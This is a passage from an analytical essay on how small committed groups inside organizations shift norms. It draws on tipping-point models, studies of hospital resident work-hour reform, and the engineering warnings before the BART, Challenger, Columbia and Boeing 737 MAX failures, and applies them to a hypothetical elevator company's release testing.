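The model correctly predicted the outcome for 23 of the 24 groups in the first four rows. Andreoni and colleagues report that it also correctly predicts the outcome in all ten of Centola's groups. This makes it more likely that the two experiments reflect the same process under different incentives.

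Participants who could set the penalty themselves set it too high and raised it as the game went on, especially after losing a lot of money to mismatches. Something similar could happen at the elevator company. If an engineer holds a release, the colleagues who have to explain the delay might make it more unpleasant to hold the next one, even if they dislike the rerun themselves.

With only six groups in each row, the difference between three and four successes means little, but the difference between five successes with the poll and none in the baseline stands out. The poll took place in round 14, when most people were likely to prefer green already. Participants knew from the start how quickly preferences would shift, so the poll didn't reveal hidden preferences, but it probably gave them a reason to expect that others were about to act. The nine engineers could easily organize an anonymous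 vote on reruns, and it might help even if everyone already suspects the result.

Faster feedback didn't help in the same way. One group changed quickly, but people in the others made fewer attempts to start a change than in the baseline, presumably because they could immediately see that most of the group was still choosing blue. A dashboard showing how many teams rerun their tests could similarly discourage the first team that considers stopping.

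Rewarding the earliest switchers produced a core of people choosing green in all six groups, but only three groups tipped. Tipping also required people who were slightly less willing to switch to follow the core, and the reward gave them no added incentive.

Differences between people can also limit the effect of a small intervention. In a coordination experiment presented at the University of Lausanne, unequal payoffs among participants made small interventions far less effective in some situations. Where small interventions did tip the group, people were worse off on average than under an alternative treatment that failed to tip it. The threshold model in *Tipping pro-environmental norm diffusion at scale* (2021) suggests that an intervention can even cause a backlash under unfavorable conditions, such as high costs of adopting the new behavior.

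The first people to stop choosing blue in Andreoni and colleagues' experiment tended to be more tolerant of risk and less fond of conforming than the rest. Most of them would have earned more if everyone had kept choosing blue, even in groups where the change succeeded.

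## Why is a company different from an experimental group?

Centola's confederates could replace the name their group used once they made up about a quarter of its members. They couldn't be fired for trying, they had as much say as any other player, and no newcomers joined halfway through. Companies differ on all of these points, so there is little reason to expect the same threshold there. Most of the differences make change harder, but a few can help a small group.

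### Who pays and who decides

Typing a new name for a face takes no longer than typing the old one, but holding a release can cost the elevator company a late penalty every time. Andreoni's experiment is closer to the company's situation because the first students to switch lost money. But those losses ended once everyone had switched. The company can still face the penalty even if everybody agrees to hold releases, and the benefit goes to passengers rather than to the people who have to explain the delay.

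Some managers may have no threshold in Granovetter's sense, because they would ship after a failed test even if every colleague held the release. They would act like the committed opponents in the naming game. If 40 of 200 employees were like this, the campaign would have no tipping point to reach.

Some people's positions also count for more than others'. The economist Timur Kuran allows for this in *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989), a model of how revolutions start. Each person publicly supports either the existing order ($y_i = 0$) or change ($y_i = 1$), and has a weight $w_i$ that reflects their influence. The weights add up to 1, and the balance of power depends on

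$$Y = \sum_i w_i\,y_i$$

In Kuran's example, a lieutenant stationed in the capital has more influence than a peasant in a remote region. Suppose that at a company of 200, one vice president has 40% of the influence, nine managers share 30%, and the other 190 people share the remaining 30%. Thirty engineers are then 15% of the staff but have less than 5% of the influence. Two managers who joined them would bring more influence than all thirty have together. The share of AI staff who sign a petition can therefore be misleading unless one also knows who signed. Unequal influence doesn't always work against minorities, because, as Kuran notes, a small but influential part of the population can carry out a revolution.

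### Thirty people in a growing company

The thirty committed engineers make up 15% of the 200-person company, above the naming game's tipping point of about 10%. If the company grows to 2,000 people and 5% of the 1,800 recruits share the engineers' view, the group gains 90 members. It is then four times as large, at 120 people, but makes up only 6% of the company, which is below the tipping point.

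Departures reduce the share further. The table assumes that the company grows by the same percentage each year for five years and that 5% of all recruits, including replacements, share the view.

| People who leave each year | Committed people after five years | Share of 2,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | 120 | 6.0% |
| 10% of everyone | 112 | 5.6% |
| 20% of the committed, 10% of the rest | 95 | 4.7% |

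Departures make less difference than growth here because most of the committed people are recent recruits by the end. They matter more once growth stops. If *r* is the share of recruits who hold the view, and *a* and *b* are the yearly departure rates of committed people and everyone else, the committed share eventually settles at

$$c = \frac{r\,b}{r\,b + (1-r)\,a}$$

If committed people and their colleagues leave at the same rate, the long-run committed share of the company is 5%, the same as among recruits. If committed people leave twice as often, it is 2.6%. The size of the original group doesn't affect this long-run share.

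This calculation may overstate the group's influence, since a recruit who agrees with the engineers may still give in when a deadline approaches, or understate it, since it assumes that nobody changes their mind after joining. Even so, it suggests that hiring can matter more than persuasion. To keep a 15% share at 2,000 people, the group would need 15% of recruits to share its view, and to reach 25% it would need 26%.

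It also suggests that the engineers should try to win while the company is small. If releases already wait when new hires arrive, the hires will learn that norm in their first month, just as they would have learned to rerun tests. A late campaign has a better chance if the thirty work in the same division. In a control software division of 60, they would be half the staff, however many salespeople the company hires.

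### Support that nobody can see

A minority can also look smaller than it is. People sometimes publicly express a preference that differs from their private one, which Kuran calls preference falsification. When many people do this, it can lead to pluralistic ignorance, in which each person wrongly believes that the others disagree with them. An engineer who privately objects to reruns but signs off on them to avoid trouble gives colleagues another reason to think that everyone else is content with reruns.

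In Kuran's model, people choose a public position by weighing two things. One is how others will treat them for it, which depends on how many people they expect to take the same side. The other is the discomfort of misrepresenting what they think. Let *x* run from 0 for someone who is privately happy with reruns to 1 for someone who is sure that releases should wait. Let *S* be the share of people expected to side publicly with waiting. If both considerations grow in a straight line, a person speaks up for waiting when

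$$x > \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{k}{2}\,(1 - 2S)$$

where *k* is the importance of reputation relative to honesty.

Suppose a company has 200 employees with equal influence and a *k* of 0.8. Thirty are committed (*x* = 1), 90 mildly prefer that releases wait (*x* = 0.7), and 80 prefer reruns (*x* = 0.2). The 30 would speak up even if they expected no support. But when 15% of the staff visibly objects to reruns, others join only if their *x* is above 0.78, so the 90 keep quiet. As a result, 85% of employees appear to favor reruns, although 60% would prefer that releases wait.

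The 90 silent objectors would speak up if they expected more than a quarter of the staff to do so. An anonymous vote showing that 60% object could create that expectation. Visible support would then rise to 60% without anyone changing their mind about the brake test. It would stay there because the remaining 80 people still prefer reruns too strongly to join.

A credible promise not to punish dissenters could have the same effect without a vote. If it lowered *k* to 0.5, the bar at 15% visible support would fall to 0.675, and the silent 90 would speak up. Dismissals have the opposite effect. Firing five of the thirty engineers would only reduce their share of the staff from 15% to 13%, but if it raised *k* to 1.1, the 90 would stay silent until they expected about 32% of the staff to speak.

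None of this works without hidden support. If the 90 were content with reruns, the vote would show that only 15% object, and the thirty would be worse off for having asked. The same is true in Kuran's model, where a jump in the opposition's expected size can't start a revolution unless enough people privately want one. A shift in private opinion can't start one by itself either, because people who have come to agree with the engineers may keep quiet for as long as they think they are alone.

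Kuran's evidence is historical. In early 1917, for example, Lenin told a Swiss audience that he didn't expect his own generation to see a revolution in Russia, and the monarchy fell that February. In *Now out of Never*, Kuran later applied the same explanation to the revolutions of 1989. He argued that East Europeans who hid their dislike of their governments misled even themselves about the chances of an uprising.

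Observers often learn of hidden support only after it has come into the open. Before then, a workforce that agrees with management looks the same as one that is afraid to disagree. Macy and Evtushenko list preference falsification and pluralistic ignorance among the explanations that researchers have offered for Iran's revolution and the Soviet collapse, but in both cases an upheaval did occur. *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?* (2019) describes simulations designed to test Kuran's model as an explanation of why such cascades are possible but rare. Simulations like these can show that the mechanism works under stated assumptions, but not whether a particular company's staff are hiding their views. A company could check by holding a secret ballot, since Kuran defines a private preference as the position a person would take in one.

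### Three hospitals and one rule

Katherine Kellogg, a researcher at MIT, did some of the most detailed field research on what happens when dissenters have to face their colleagues every day. She studied how hospitals responded to a limit on the working hours of surgical residents, the doctors training to be surgeons. American residents had traditionally worked 100 to 120 hours a week. After a campaign by patient safety and residents' rights activists, the body that accredits their training limited them to 80 hours a week from July 2003.

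Kellogg compared two hospitals, under the pseudonyms Advent and Bayshore, in *Operating Room* (2009), and compared Advent with a third, Calhoun, in *Making the Cut* (2012). Directors at all three supported the change and set up teams of residents to work overnight. All three hospitals therefore had the public statements, written rules and resources, but a daily habit still had to change. To leave on time, interns, who were in their first year, had to hand unfinished routine work to the night team, which often meant giving it to someone more senior.

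Surgical custom forbade this. Residents admired the "iron man" who never handed anything off and practically lived in the hospital. Many senior residents defended the custom, although the new system cut their own hours too. They insulted interns who tried to leave, gave interesting operations to those who stayed late, and gossiped to the staff surgeons, who had great influence over residents' training and careers. Most interns soon stopped trying to leave.

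In both comparisons, the hospital with the larger share of supporters failed to change.

| People counted | Hospital | Supporters at the start | Practice at the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Residents of all ranks | Advent | 32 of 48 (67%) | Handoffs at 91% of shift changes |
| Residents of all ranks | Bayshore | 34 of 40 (85%) | Handoffs at none |
| Chief residents and interns | Advent | 10 of 14 (71%) | All 14 used the new practices consistently |
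| Chief residents and interns | Calhoun | 13 of 16 (81%) | 3 of 16 did |

The first two rows count every intern as a supporter because interns stood to benefit. Among the more senior residents, supporters were 43% at Advent and 65% at Bayshore, so the pattern is the same without interns. All these shares are far larger than the 25% that was enough in the face-naming game. However, the shares that include interns may be a poor guide to influence, because most of the supporters were interns, who had the least influence.

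Kellogg traces the difference between Advent and Bayshore to an afternoon meeting. At Advent, the whole surgical team (the chief resident, a senior resident, the intern and usually the night resident) met in private to go over the day's patients. The schedule assigned people to teams at random, so some teams had no defenders of the old custom for a month or more. Bayshore had such teams too, but they met in a lounge where other residents were using the computers, and usually only two members attended. Advent's lounge had a television and no computers, so nobody there thought of it as a place to work.

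Supporters at both hospitals complained about the "old school" residents over lunch about equally often. But only Advent gave everyone whose work had to change a chance to meet and agree on how to change it. One Advent intern said he no longer had time to write patient notes before the first operation. The night resident offered to write them, and the chief agreed that the intern could finish them later in the day if the night had been busy. A night resident at Bayshore made a similar offer to an intern. One night she was too busy to follow through, and the chief blamed the intern, who also blamed himself.

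Night residents who disliked handoffs then made the new system fail by "forgetting" the tasks that interns gave them, which delayed operations and angered the staff surgeons. Advent's interns kept handing work over, and the chiefs who supported them could point to teams where it went smoothly. These chiefs suggested replacing the most resistant night residents with a single intern. The staff surgeons refused at first, but gave in ten and a half months after the program began. Supporters at Bayshore proposed the same change, but by then they had largely stopped attempting handoffs, so the staff surgeons there had no crisis to solve and could keep refusing.

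Advent's defenders changed after the old practice had become more trouble than the new one and they had seen the new one work. This doesn't look much like the naming game, where people switch because they keep hearing the new name. For the nine test engineers at the elevator company, the equivalent would be a regular meeting with the release manager and whoever has to call the customer, without those who defend reruns. The engineers can't work out who will tell the customer by meeting only with each other, even if they agree that reruns are a disgrace.

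Kellogg spent 15 months at Advent and Bayshore and tracked 101 shift changes, so the account of what happened, and in what order, is convincing. The explanation is less certain, because Kellogg looked for it after seeing the results. Advent's reformers may also have been more skillful in ways that an observer would miss. However, Advent's residents worked out the new practices in meetings where no defender was present and didn't attempt this in mixed teams. The hospital's general culture doesn't easily explain that difference, which supports Kellogg's explanation. Kellogg doesn't establish how many reformers such a change requires.

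### When allies change sides

Calhoun's reformers organized themselves as Advent's had, but their coalition split. At both hospitals, defenders of the old practices called the new ones weak and feminine, and aimed these insults at the men who supported the change. At Calhoun, all seven male supporters worried about how this made them look, and by the end of the year they had all stopped using the new practices. At Advent, none of the six male supporters expressed this worry, and none stopped using the new practices.

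Kellogg argues this happened because men at Calhoun already felt their position was under threat. By chance, three of its eight chief residents that year were women, compared with one of seven at Advent. The three women continued to support the reform. Female interns used the new practices under them but dropped those practices under male chiefs. Residents also falsified the time sheets that went to the accrediting body, so the reform looked successful on paper.

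In *Some Effects of Proportions on Group Life* (1977), the sociologist Rosabeth Moss Kanter gave a different account of how numbers affect a minority, based on women in the sales force of a large American company. Where a minority made up less than about 15% of a group, its members became "tokens", whom everyone noticed and treated as representatives of their kind. The majority exaggerated its differences from the tokens, who found it hard to support one another. Kanter expected that as a minority's share rose toward 35%, its members could form alliances and influence the group.

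By that standard, Calhoun's female chiefs should have been in a stronger position than the one at Advent. They may have been, and Kellogg's account suggests that this alarmed the men. A growing minority can gain allies and provoke more resistance at the same time, which a model with a single tipping point leaves out.

Kanter's work mainly concerns people who can't hide what makes them different, while an engineer can hide an opinion about brake tests. Once the engineer speaks, though, colleagues may treat them similarly, dismissing each new objection as what "the safety people" always say. The thirty engineers would be at Kanter's 15% boundary in the company of 200 and far below it once the company grew to 2,000. Observation at one company can show what it is like to be a token, but the 15% is a rough category, not a measured threshold.

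The evidence from Calhoun is thinner than the evidence from Bayshore. It comes from interviews at the beginning and end of the year, which show what residents felt and remembered but not how often the insults occurred. Advent is also the only success in both comparisons, so anything else unusual about it might explain its result. For instance, Advent expected an inspection by the accrediting body that year, though Kellogg argues that Calhoun was under more pressure because it introduced its program when the limit was already binding. The research followed each hospital for only about a year after the change began, so it can't show whether Advent's new practice lasted.

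Two of the three groups of reformers lost, even though all three had advantages that safety minorities often lack, including a rule imposed from outside, support from the directors and extra staff. In the limit's first year, interns complied with it in only a third of general surgery programs, according to a national study that Kellogg cites.

### Working through the hierarchy

Some internal reformers go straight to the people in charge instead of trying to win over their colleagues. Organizational researchers Jane Dutton and Susan Ashford call this "issue selling", an attempt to direct top managers' attention to a problem. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Issue Selling in the Organization* describes a study in which managers at a hospital recounted successful and unsuccessful attempts. One tactic was packaging, such as presenting an issue through the logic of a business plan.

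At the elevator company, the engineers might stop calling reruns a disgrace and instead estimate what a recall would cost. This could get them a hearing with the vice president, who has 40% of the influence in the example above. But if they justify holding releases by the money it saves, a late penalty larger than the expected savings becomes a reason to ship.

The managers described failures as well as successes, which helps because successful pitches alone can't show what made them work. But the accounts came from a single organization and relied on memory, according to MIT Sloan Management Review. A manager whose proposal succeeded may credit the presentation when the actual reason was that the budget had room that month. Research like this is better at showing which tactics managers use than how much difference each one makes.

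Other reformers stay for years and push for change in small ways. In *Tempered Radicalism and the Politics of Ambivalence and Change*, Debra Meyerson and Maureen Scully call them "tempered radicals", people who are committed to their organization and also to a cause that may be at odds with its dominant culture. Meyerson later presented the approach as an alternative to leaving, giving in or blending in. In Hirschman's terms, it is a form of voice that someone can keep up for a whole career.

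Members of the committed minority in the models never give way, but tempered radicals choose their battles. Meyerson (2004) writes that some work so quietly that others may not see them as rebels. This probably helps them keep their jobs, but it may weaken their influence, since Moscovici's confederates lost most of their effect when they were inconsistent. One way to avoid this is to compromise on most things but never on one. An engineer who accepts the schedule, the budget and the test equipment but never approves a rerun still sends a consistent signal about reruns.

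The research on tempered radicals began with 30 interviews across a wide range of occupations. Meyerson then interviewed 182 people at three companies and 56 other professionals who described themselves as change agents. Interviews on this scale can document strategies and the strain of divided loyalties, but they are a poor way to find out how often the strategies work, because people who failed and gave up are less likely to call themselves change agents, and those who lost their jobs are no longer at the company to interview.

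## What happened when engineers warned of danger from inside?

In the best-documented cases, managers overruled the engineers, and practice changed mainly after an accident. The engineers who warned of danger weren't always a small minority. The night before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart, no engineer at the company that made its boosters argued for launching. But the engineers had no authority to stop the launch, and their objections never reached the senior officials who had that authority and might have used it.

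### Three engineers at BART

Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART), the rail system around San Francisco, was planned with self-driving trains, and Westinghouse was building the control system. In the early 1970s, three BART engineers, Holger Hjortsvang, Max Blankenzee and Robert Bruder, concluded that Westinghouse wasn't testing it properly and that BART was supervising the work too loosely. They told their managers, who did little, and then told Daniel Helix, a member of BART's board, who went to the press. Hjortsvang told the journalist Gordon Friedlander that approaching Helix was a last-ditch attempt to get management's attention, and that the worst outcome was for Helix to go public.

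In late February 1972, a consultant presented the criticisms to the board, and the contractors defended their work. The board voted ten to two to back management, according to the Online Ethics Center, which notes that one source gives the vote as eight to two. Managers then identified the three engineers, who had stayed anonymous until that point, and told them to resign or be fired. When they refused to resign, BART fired them without giving written reasons. Hjortsvang says the general manager accused them of disloyalty.

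By going to the board, the engineers had turned a technical question into a vote of confidence in management. The directors couldn't test a train control system themselves, so they had to decide whether to trust management or engineers who wouldn't give their names.

The engineers had more success outside BART. Members of the California Society of Professional Engineers reviewed the engineers' concerns and agreed with the main points, and the society sent a critical report to the State Senate. The legislature's staff then studied the project and concluded that it was going badly, but they ignored what had happened to the engineers. On October 2, 1972, three weeks after BART began carrying passengers, a short circuit in a transistor corrupted a speed command, and a train ran off the end of the line at Fremont into a pile of sand.

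The accident supported the engineers' concerns, though *Bay Area Rapid Transit Case* slightly overstates this by calling it decisive confirmation. The engineers had criticized the testing in general and hadn't predicted this fault, but better testing should have revealed that one failed component could send a train the wrong speed command. Afterwards, BART kept its trains farther apart and modified the control equipment. The three engineers sued for $885,000 and settled for a total of $75,000.

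### How damage to the O-rings became normal

Morton Thiokol built the shuttle's two booster rockets for NASA in segments. Two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup, sealed each joint against burning gas. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reported that neither Thiokol nor NASA expected hot gas to touch the rings, and traced how both responded when it did.

| Date | What engineers found | What Thiokol and NASA did |
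| --- | --- | --- |
| 1977 | The joint opened under pressure, although the design analysis said it would close | Kept the basic design, which a NASA engineer had called unacceptable |
| November 1981 | Gas had eaten 0.053 inches into a primary ring | Kept flying and left the damage out of the next flight's readiness reviews |
| 1982 | The backup ring might not seal once the joint had opened | Reclassified the joint as having no reliable backup, then waived the rule that required one |
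| February 1984 | Gas had damaged two primary rings on one flight | Accepted erosion of up to 0.090 inches, because a ring missing 0.095 inches had sealed in a test |
| January 1985 | Soot had passed the primary ring in two main joints after the coldest launch so far, at 53°F | Called the condition "not desirable but... acceptable" |
| April 1985 | A primary ring in a nozzle joint had never sealed and had lost 0.171 inches, and the backup was damaged too | Placed a formal constraint on launches and waived it for six flights in a row |

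In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance. When a part behaves in a way its designers didn't expect, engineers study it, find a reason to consider the risk tolerable, and record that reason. They then judge the next flight against this record instead of the original design. After a few repetitions, damage that would once have alarmed them looks routine. On Vaughan's account, this can happen without anyone breaking a rule or knowingly risking lives.

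The commission was harsher. One of its members, the physicist Richard Feynman, compared the flights to Russian roulette, because each safe return made people more comfortable with a joint that nobody had fixed. The damage in April 1985 seems to support this view, since it was almost twice the maximum in the engineers' analysis. But the managers attributed the damage to a ring that had been faulty from the start. They thought a leak test had missed the fault because the pressure was too low, so they raised the test pressure.

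Both organizations knew that a stronger leak test could blow holes in the putty that protected the rings, giving hot gas a path to them. The share of flights with nozzle-joint damage had risen from 12% to 56% after an earlier increase in test pressure, and it rose to 88% after this one. This fits Vaughan's account well, because each decision had a documented reason even as the damage became more common.

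In July 1985, Roger Boisjoly, who worked on the seals at Thiokol, warned Robert Lund, the vice president of engineering, that the company could lose a flight and its crew. He asked for a dedicated team, and Lund set one up within weeks. In October, another Thiokol engineer, Robert Ebeling, opened a report with the word "HELP!" and complained that only eight to ten engineers really supported the effort. Ebeling came to believe that Thiokol should stop shipping motors, but later testified that he hadn't told the right people.

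The dissenters had won some resources, and NASA had a written constraint on launches, but the shuttle kept flying. In December, NASA asked Thiokol to close long-standing problems. Thiokol's Brian Russell requested closure of the O-ring problem, although the company was still looking for a solution. Asked why, he told the commission, "Because I was asked to do it." NASA's tracking system listed the problem as closed on January 23, 1986, five days before Challenger launched. A NASA manager later called the listing a mistake.

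### The night before the launch

On January 27, Thiokol's engineers in Utah learned that the temperature at the launch site in Florida might fall to 18°F overnight. They feared that the cold would make the rubber rings too stiff to follow the metal as the joint opened. In a test at 100°F, a ring had stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F it had lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it hadn't regained contact after ten minutes.

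At 8:45 that evening, they presented their concerns by telephone to NASA managers in Alabama and Florida. Lund recommended against launching if the rings were colder than 53°F. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran NASA's booster project, objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule the night before a launch, and that NASA might have to wait until April to satisfy it. George Hardy, a senior NASA engineering manager, said he was appalled by the recommendation but wouldn't launch against the contractor's advice. Thiokol's program manager, Joseph Kilminster, also declined to recommend a launch.

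At 10:30 the engineers had won, unless their own company changed its mind. Kilminster asked for five minutes off the line, and the break lasted about thirty. The Presidential Commission reports that four vice presidents and about ten engineers joined the discussion. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, kept arguing, using photographs and a sketch, until each saw that he wasn't getting through. According to Boisjoly, no engineer spoke in favor of launching. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager present, said they had to make a management decision and told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The four vice presidents then made the decision among themselves, and Kilminster went back on the line to recommend the launch.

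Most people in the room opposed the launch, but in terms of Kuran's model, four people had all the weight. Lund was the only one of the four who had argued the engineers' case, so the engineers lost their only vote when he changed sides. Lund explained that Thiokol had always had to prove to NASA that it was ready to fly, but that night he felt he had to prove that the motor would fail, and he couldn't.

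When the call resumed, a NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Boisjoly still opposed the launch but accepted that managers had the right to decide after hearing the engineers. In the morning, Mulloy told his center's director that the issue had been raised and resolved. Four senior officials, including the launch director, testified that they had never heard of Thiokol's objections. The launch director said he wouldn't have launched if he had known. That is easy to say after an accident, but because nobody spoke up on the call, he never got to make the decision knowing about the objections.

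Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative in Florida, argued with the NASA managers there during the break and after the call. He said he wouldn't want to explain the launch to a board of inquiry. They told him it wasn't his concern and that they would pass on his views in an advisory capacity. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing its crew of seven. The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position at NASA's urging, in order to accommodate a major customer.

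McDonald alerted the commission to the teleconference, according to the Online Ethics Center, and both he and Boisjoly testified about it. Thiokol then took away much of McDonald's responsibility, but reversed course after members of Congress threatened its NASA contracts. McDonald went on to lead the redesign of the joint and become a vice president. Boisjoly felt shunned at work and in his town, left the company, and suffered from post-traumatic stress. He sued Thiokol without success and spent years lecturing on engineering ethics. The two men had given similar testimony, but McDonald recovered his position because outsiders with power over the company intervened for him.

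### Was the engineers' case too weak?

Some critics have put more of the blame on the engineers' presentation. Boisjoly admitted during the call that he couldn't quantify his concern. Soot had also passed the rings on a flight at 75°F, so cold wasn't the only cause. Mulloy could cite two tests in which a ring had sealed at 30°F, although not in a real joint. Thiokol had also been inconsistent. After the coldest flight, it had told NASA that cold made such damage more likely, that the damage might recur on the next flight, and that this was acceptable.

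The people on the call compared temperatures only for the flights on which gas had damaged the main joints, so nobody presented what may have been the most persuasive evidence. Those seven flights took place at temperatures from 53°F to 75°F and showed no obvious pattern. The commission added the undamaged flights to the comparison. Damage had occurred on all four flights at 63°F or below but on only three of the twenty at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the seven damaged flights would include all four of the coldest only about one time in 300.

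Edward Tufte, an expert on statistical graphics, argued in *Visual Explanations* (1997) that a good chart of this relationship could have prevented the launch. Boisjoly and several co-authors replied that Tufte's chart relied on temperatures the engineers didn't have that night and mixed air temperatures with ring temperatures. They also said it showed overall damage, whereas they worried that gas would get past a stiff ring before it sealed.

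The reply explains why the engineers had no such chart that night, but not why neither organization made one in the year before, when cold was already a known concern. Even a chart might not have satisfied managers who wanted proof that the seal would fail. Feynman pointed out during the hearings that nobody could have proved this, because five of the six main joints on Challenger's boosters held.

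### Columbia and the missing photographs

NASA redesigned the joint, but a similar norm had developed around another part. Insulating foam often broke off the shuttle's fuel tank during launch, and shuttles kept returning safely. On January 16, 2003, a piece hit Columbia's left wing. According to a NASA case study (2013), analysts saw at once that this strike was unusual because nobody had seen such a large one so late in the ascent. No camera had a clear view of the damage.

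Engineers therefore wanted the military to photograph the wing in orbit. The official investigation, reproduced by Spaceflight Now, lists three separate requests for images by engineers or managers. Rodney Rocha, a NASA structural engineer who co-chaired the team assessing the debris, sent one to a manager in his own engineering division, asking whether they could "beg" for outside help. Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, ended the effort the next day after asking around and finding nobody with a formal requirement for the pictures. Rocha's request didn't count as a formal requirement because it had gone through the engineering hierarchy instead of the shuttle program.

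Rocha wrote an email calling the decision wrong and bordering on irresponsible. He showed it to a colleague but never sent it to his superiors, and later said he had felt too junior to confront Ham. His team was in much the same position as Thiokol's engineers. To get the pictures, it had to show that the damage was dangerous, which it couldn't do without them.

Columbia broke up on its return on February 1, killing all seven crew members. The investigators counted at least eight missed opportunities to discover the damage. They also judged that another shuttle might have been able to rescue the crew if NASA had found the damage early enough, so the unsent email could have helped save them if it had been sent.

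Officially, NASA gave its staff more power than the BART engineers had. Its managers told the investigators that any employee could stop an operation at the first sign of a problem. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *The Accident's Organizational Causes* concluded that this wasn't true in practice. NASA didn't threaten Rocha beforehand or punish him afterward. He stayed silent because he thought someone of his rank shouldn't speak to Ham. After the accident, NASA inspected the heat shield on every shuttle flight and set up new safety offices.

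### Boeing's dissenters

At Boeing, many more people raised concerns, about different problems and at different times. Two crashes of the 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor. A Boeing engineer had asked in 2015 whether the system was vulnerable to this failure, but Boeing kept the design.

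The best-known dissenters had warned about problems other than MCAS. Curtis Ewbank, an engineer, had worked on a proposal for synthetic airspeed, a system that checks speed readings against other data. Managers rejected it three times, citing cost and the possible need to retrain pilots, according to Ewbank's internal ethics complaint, as reported by HeraldNet. The system wasn't directly related to MCAS but might have exposed the faulty sensor. Ewbank resigned in 2015, rejoined Boeing in 2018, and wrote to the Senate in 2020, according to AirInsight's *Insight Monday 22 June 2020* (2020). Ed Pierson, a manager at the 737 factory, had urged his superiors in mid-2018 to pause production because overworked staff were making mistakes. Constantine Cannon, Pierson's law firm, says the House investigation confirmed his concerns, but investigators attributed the crashes mainly to the plane's design.

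The House Transportation Committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) blamed faulty technical assumptions by Boeing's engineers, secretive management, and weak oversight by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Unlike Thiokol's engineers, Boeing's were therefore not united against their managers, and a vice president who wanted reassurance about the MAX could find engineers who sincerely gave it.

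The dissenters influenced the law more than the plane. The Senate Commerce Committee credits Ewbank, Pierson and others with information and recommendations that shaped the aviation safety act of December 2020. Boeing's practice did not keep up with the new rules. In January 2024, a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight, and a group of experts soon reported serious flaws in the company's safety culture.

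That April, Sam Salehpour, an engineer on the 787, told the Senate he had warned for three years about gaps between fuselage sections and that managers had told him to "shut up" (Fortune, 2024). He also said Boeing had moved him to another plane in retaliation. Boeing replied that concerns about the 787's structure were inaccurate. In June, Sam Mohawk, a quality inspector, alleged that the company had lost track of hundreds of faulty 737 parts (Versprille and Johnsson, 2024, *Boeing whistleblower alleges plane maker lost track*).

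John Barnett, a former quality manager on Boeing's 787, reported metal shavings near flight-control wiring and faults in the oxygen systems. He accused Boeing of retaliation in a legal case that began in 2017, and he was still giving testimony in it when he killed himself in March 2024. His family sued a year later. In a settlement filed in September 2025, Boeing agreed to pay $50,000 for the wrongful death claim, and the wider terms were not disclosed, according to Claims Journal's *Boeing Settles Whistleblower Suit Over Suicide of Quality Inspector* (2025). Boeing denied contributing to Barnett's death and said it had addressed the issues he raised years earlier.

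In November 2025, a judge dismissed the criminal case over the MAX at the Justice Department's request, under a deal that committed Boeing to more than $1.1 billion in payments and investments. In 2026, Boeing's safety chief, Don Ruhmann, emphasized protecting employees who report concerns as production increases, according to *Boeing-Sicherheitschef will Beschäftigte beim Melden von Bedenken schützen*, an article on a German aviation site. But a former manager at Wisk Aero, Boeing's air taxi subsidiary, alleges in a lawsuit that Wisk cut required software tests to meet a deadline and fired him for reporting it internally, as Popa (2026) reported in July in *Boeing's autonomous air taxi subsidiary faces a whistleblower lawsuit*. If that is true, the norm at Wisk resembles the one at the elevator company.

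### Warnings that leave no trace

These cases are famous because something went wrong, so they are a poor guide to how often managers ignore warnings or how often the warnings are right. At midday on January 27, hours before the Challenger teleconference, NASA called off that day's launch because of high crosswinds. Few people remember that decision, although it moved the launch to the freezing morning that the engineers argued about that evening. Hardy testified that the argument with Thiokol was much like discussions before many earlier flights. Nobody knows how many of those discussions prevented an accident or how many delayed a launch unnecessarily.

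False alarms disappear in a similar way. McDonald gave NASA three reasons to cancel the launch: the O-rings, rough seas where ships would recover the boosters, and ice on the launch pad. Rockwell, which built the shuttle itself, also thought the ice made it unsafe to launch. Ice didn't cause the accident, so hardly anyone now studies how NASA handled that warning. Salehpour may also have overstated the danger from the 787's gaps. AirInsight cites an analysis by another former Boeing employee suggesting that it was much smaller than he claimed.

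The famous cases could mislead people about how often engineers' warnings are correct and how often managers ignore them. Suppose engineers give 1,000 serious warnings, of which 100 are correct. Managers act on 60 of the correct ones, and ten of the 40 they ignore end in disaster. If the public hears only about those ten, it sees only cases where the engineer was right and the managers didn't listen, even though just a tenth of all the warnings were correct and managers acted on most of those. Estimating the real rates of success and retaliation requires other evidence, such as surveys.

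Warnings that managers act on do occasionally become public. In 2024, a Boeing employee in South Carolina reported that colleagues might have skipped required inspections on the 787. The head of the 787 program thanked the employee, and Boeing told the FAA, which required the company to reinspect every 787 still in production, according to Fortune (2024). Boeing was under intense scrutiny at the time, so this case may not be typical. *Boeing fights off fresh whistleblower allegations* (Koenig, 2024) quotes the company as saying that employee reports had "exploded" and that this was what it wanted. The increase could mean that employees had come to trust the reporting system or were seeing more defects. Either way, managers would have had more false alarms to sort from the real ones.

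## How often does whistleblowing work, and what protects those who do it?

In a 2011 survey of American workers, about one in five of those who had reported wrongdoing said they suffered retaliation. Among employees who exposed large corporate frauds under their own names, about four in five lost their jobs or had them significantly changed. Nobody has comparable figures for engineers who warn of danger, and researchers know little about how often any kind of report succeeds. Recent laws protect some AI staff who report a danger, but none lets an engineer hold back a release.

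### Who reports, and what happens to them

The survey results that CFA Institute quotes imply that, out of every 1,000 workers, 450 saw wrongdoing and about 290 reported it. About 64 of those 290 said they suffered retaliation. Of the roughly 160 who kept quiet, about 70 cited fear of retaliation, so more than half must have had some other reason.

Miceli, Near and Dworkin write in *A Word to the Wise*, a review of the research for managers and lawmakers, that many people who see wrongdoing do nothing because they expect nobody to correct it, and that they are often right. The review also states that most witnesses stay silent, which conflicts with the survey's 65% who reported. The two sources may be counting different things, since only some researchers count a word with a supervisor as a report.

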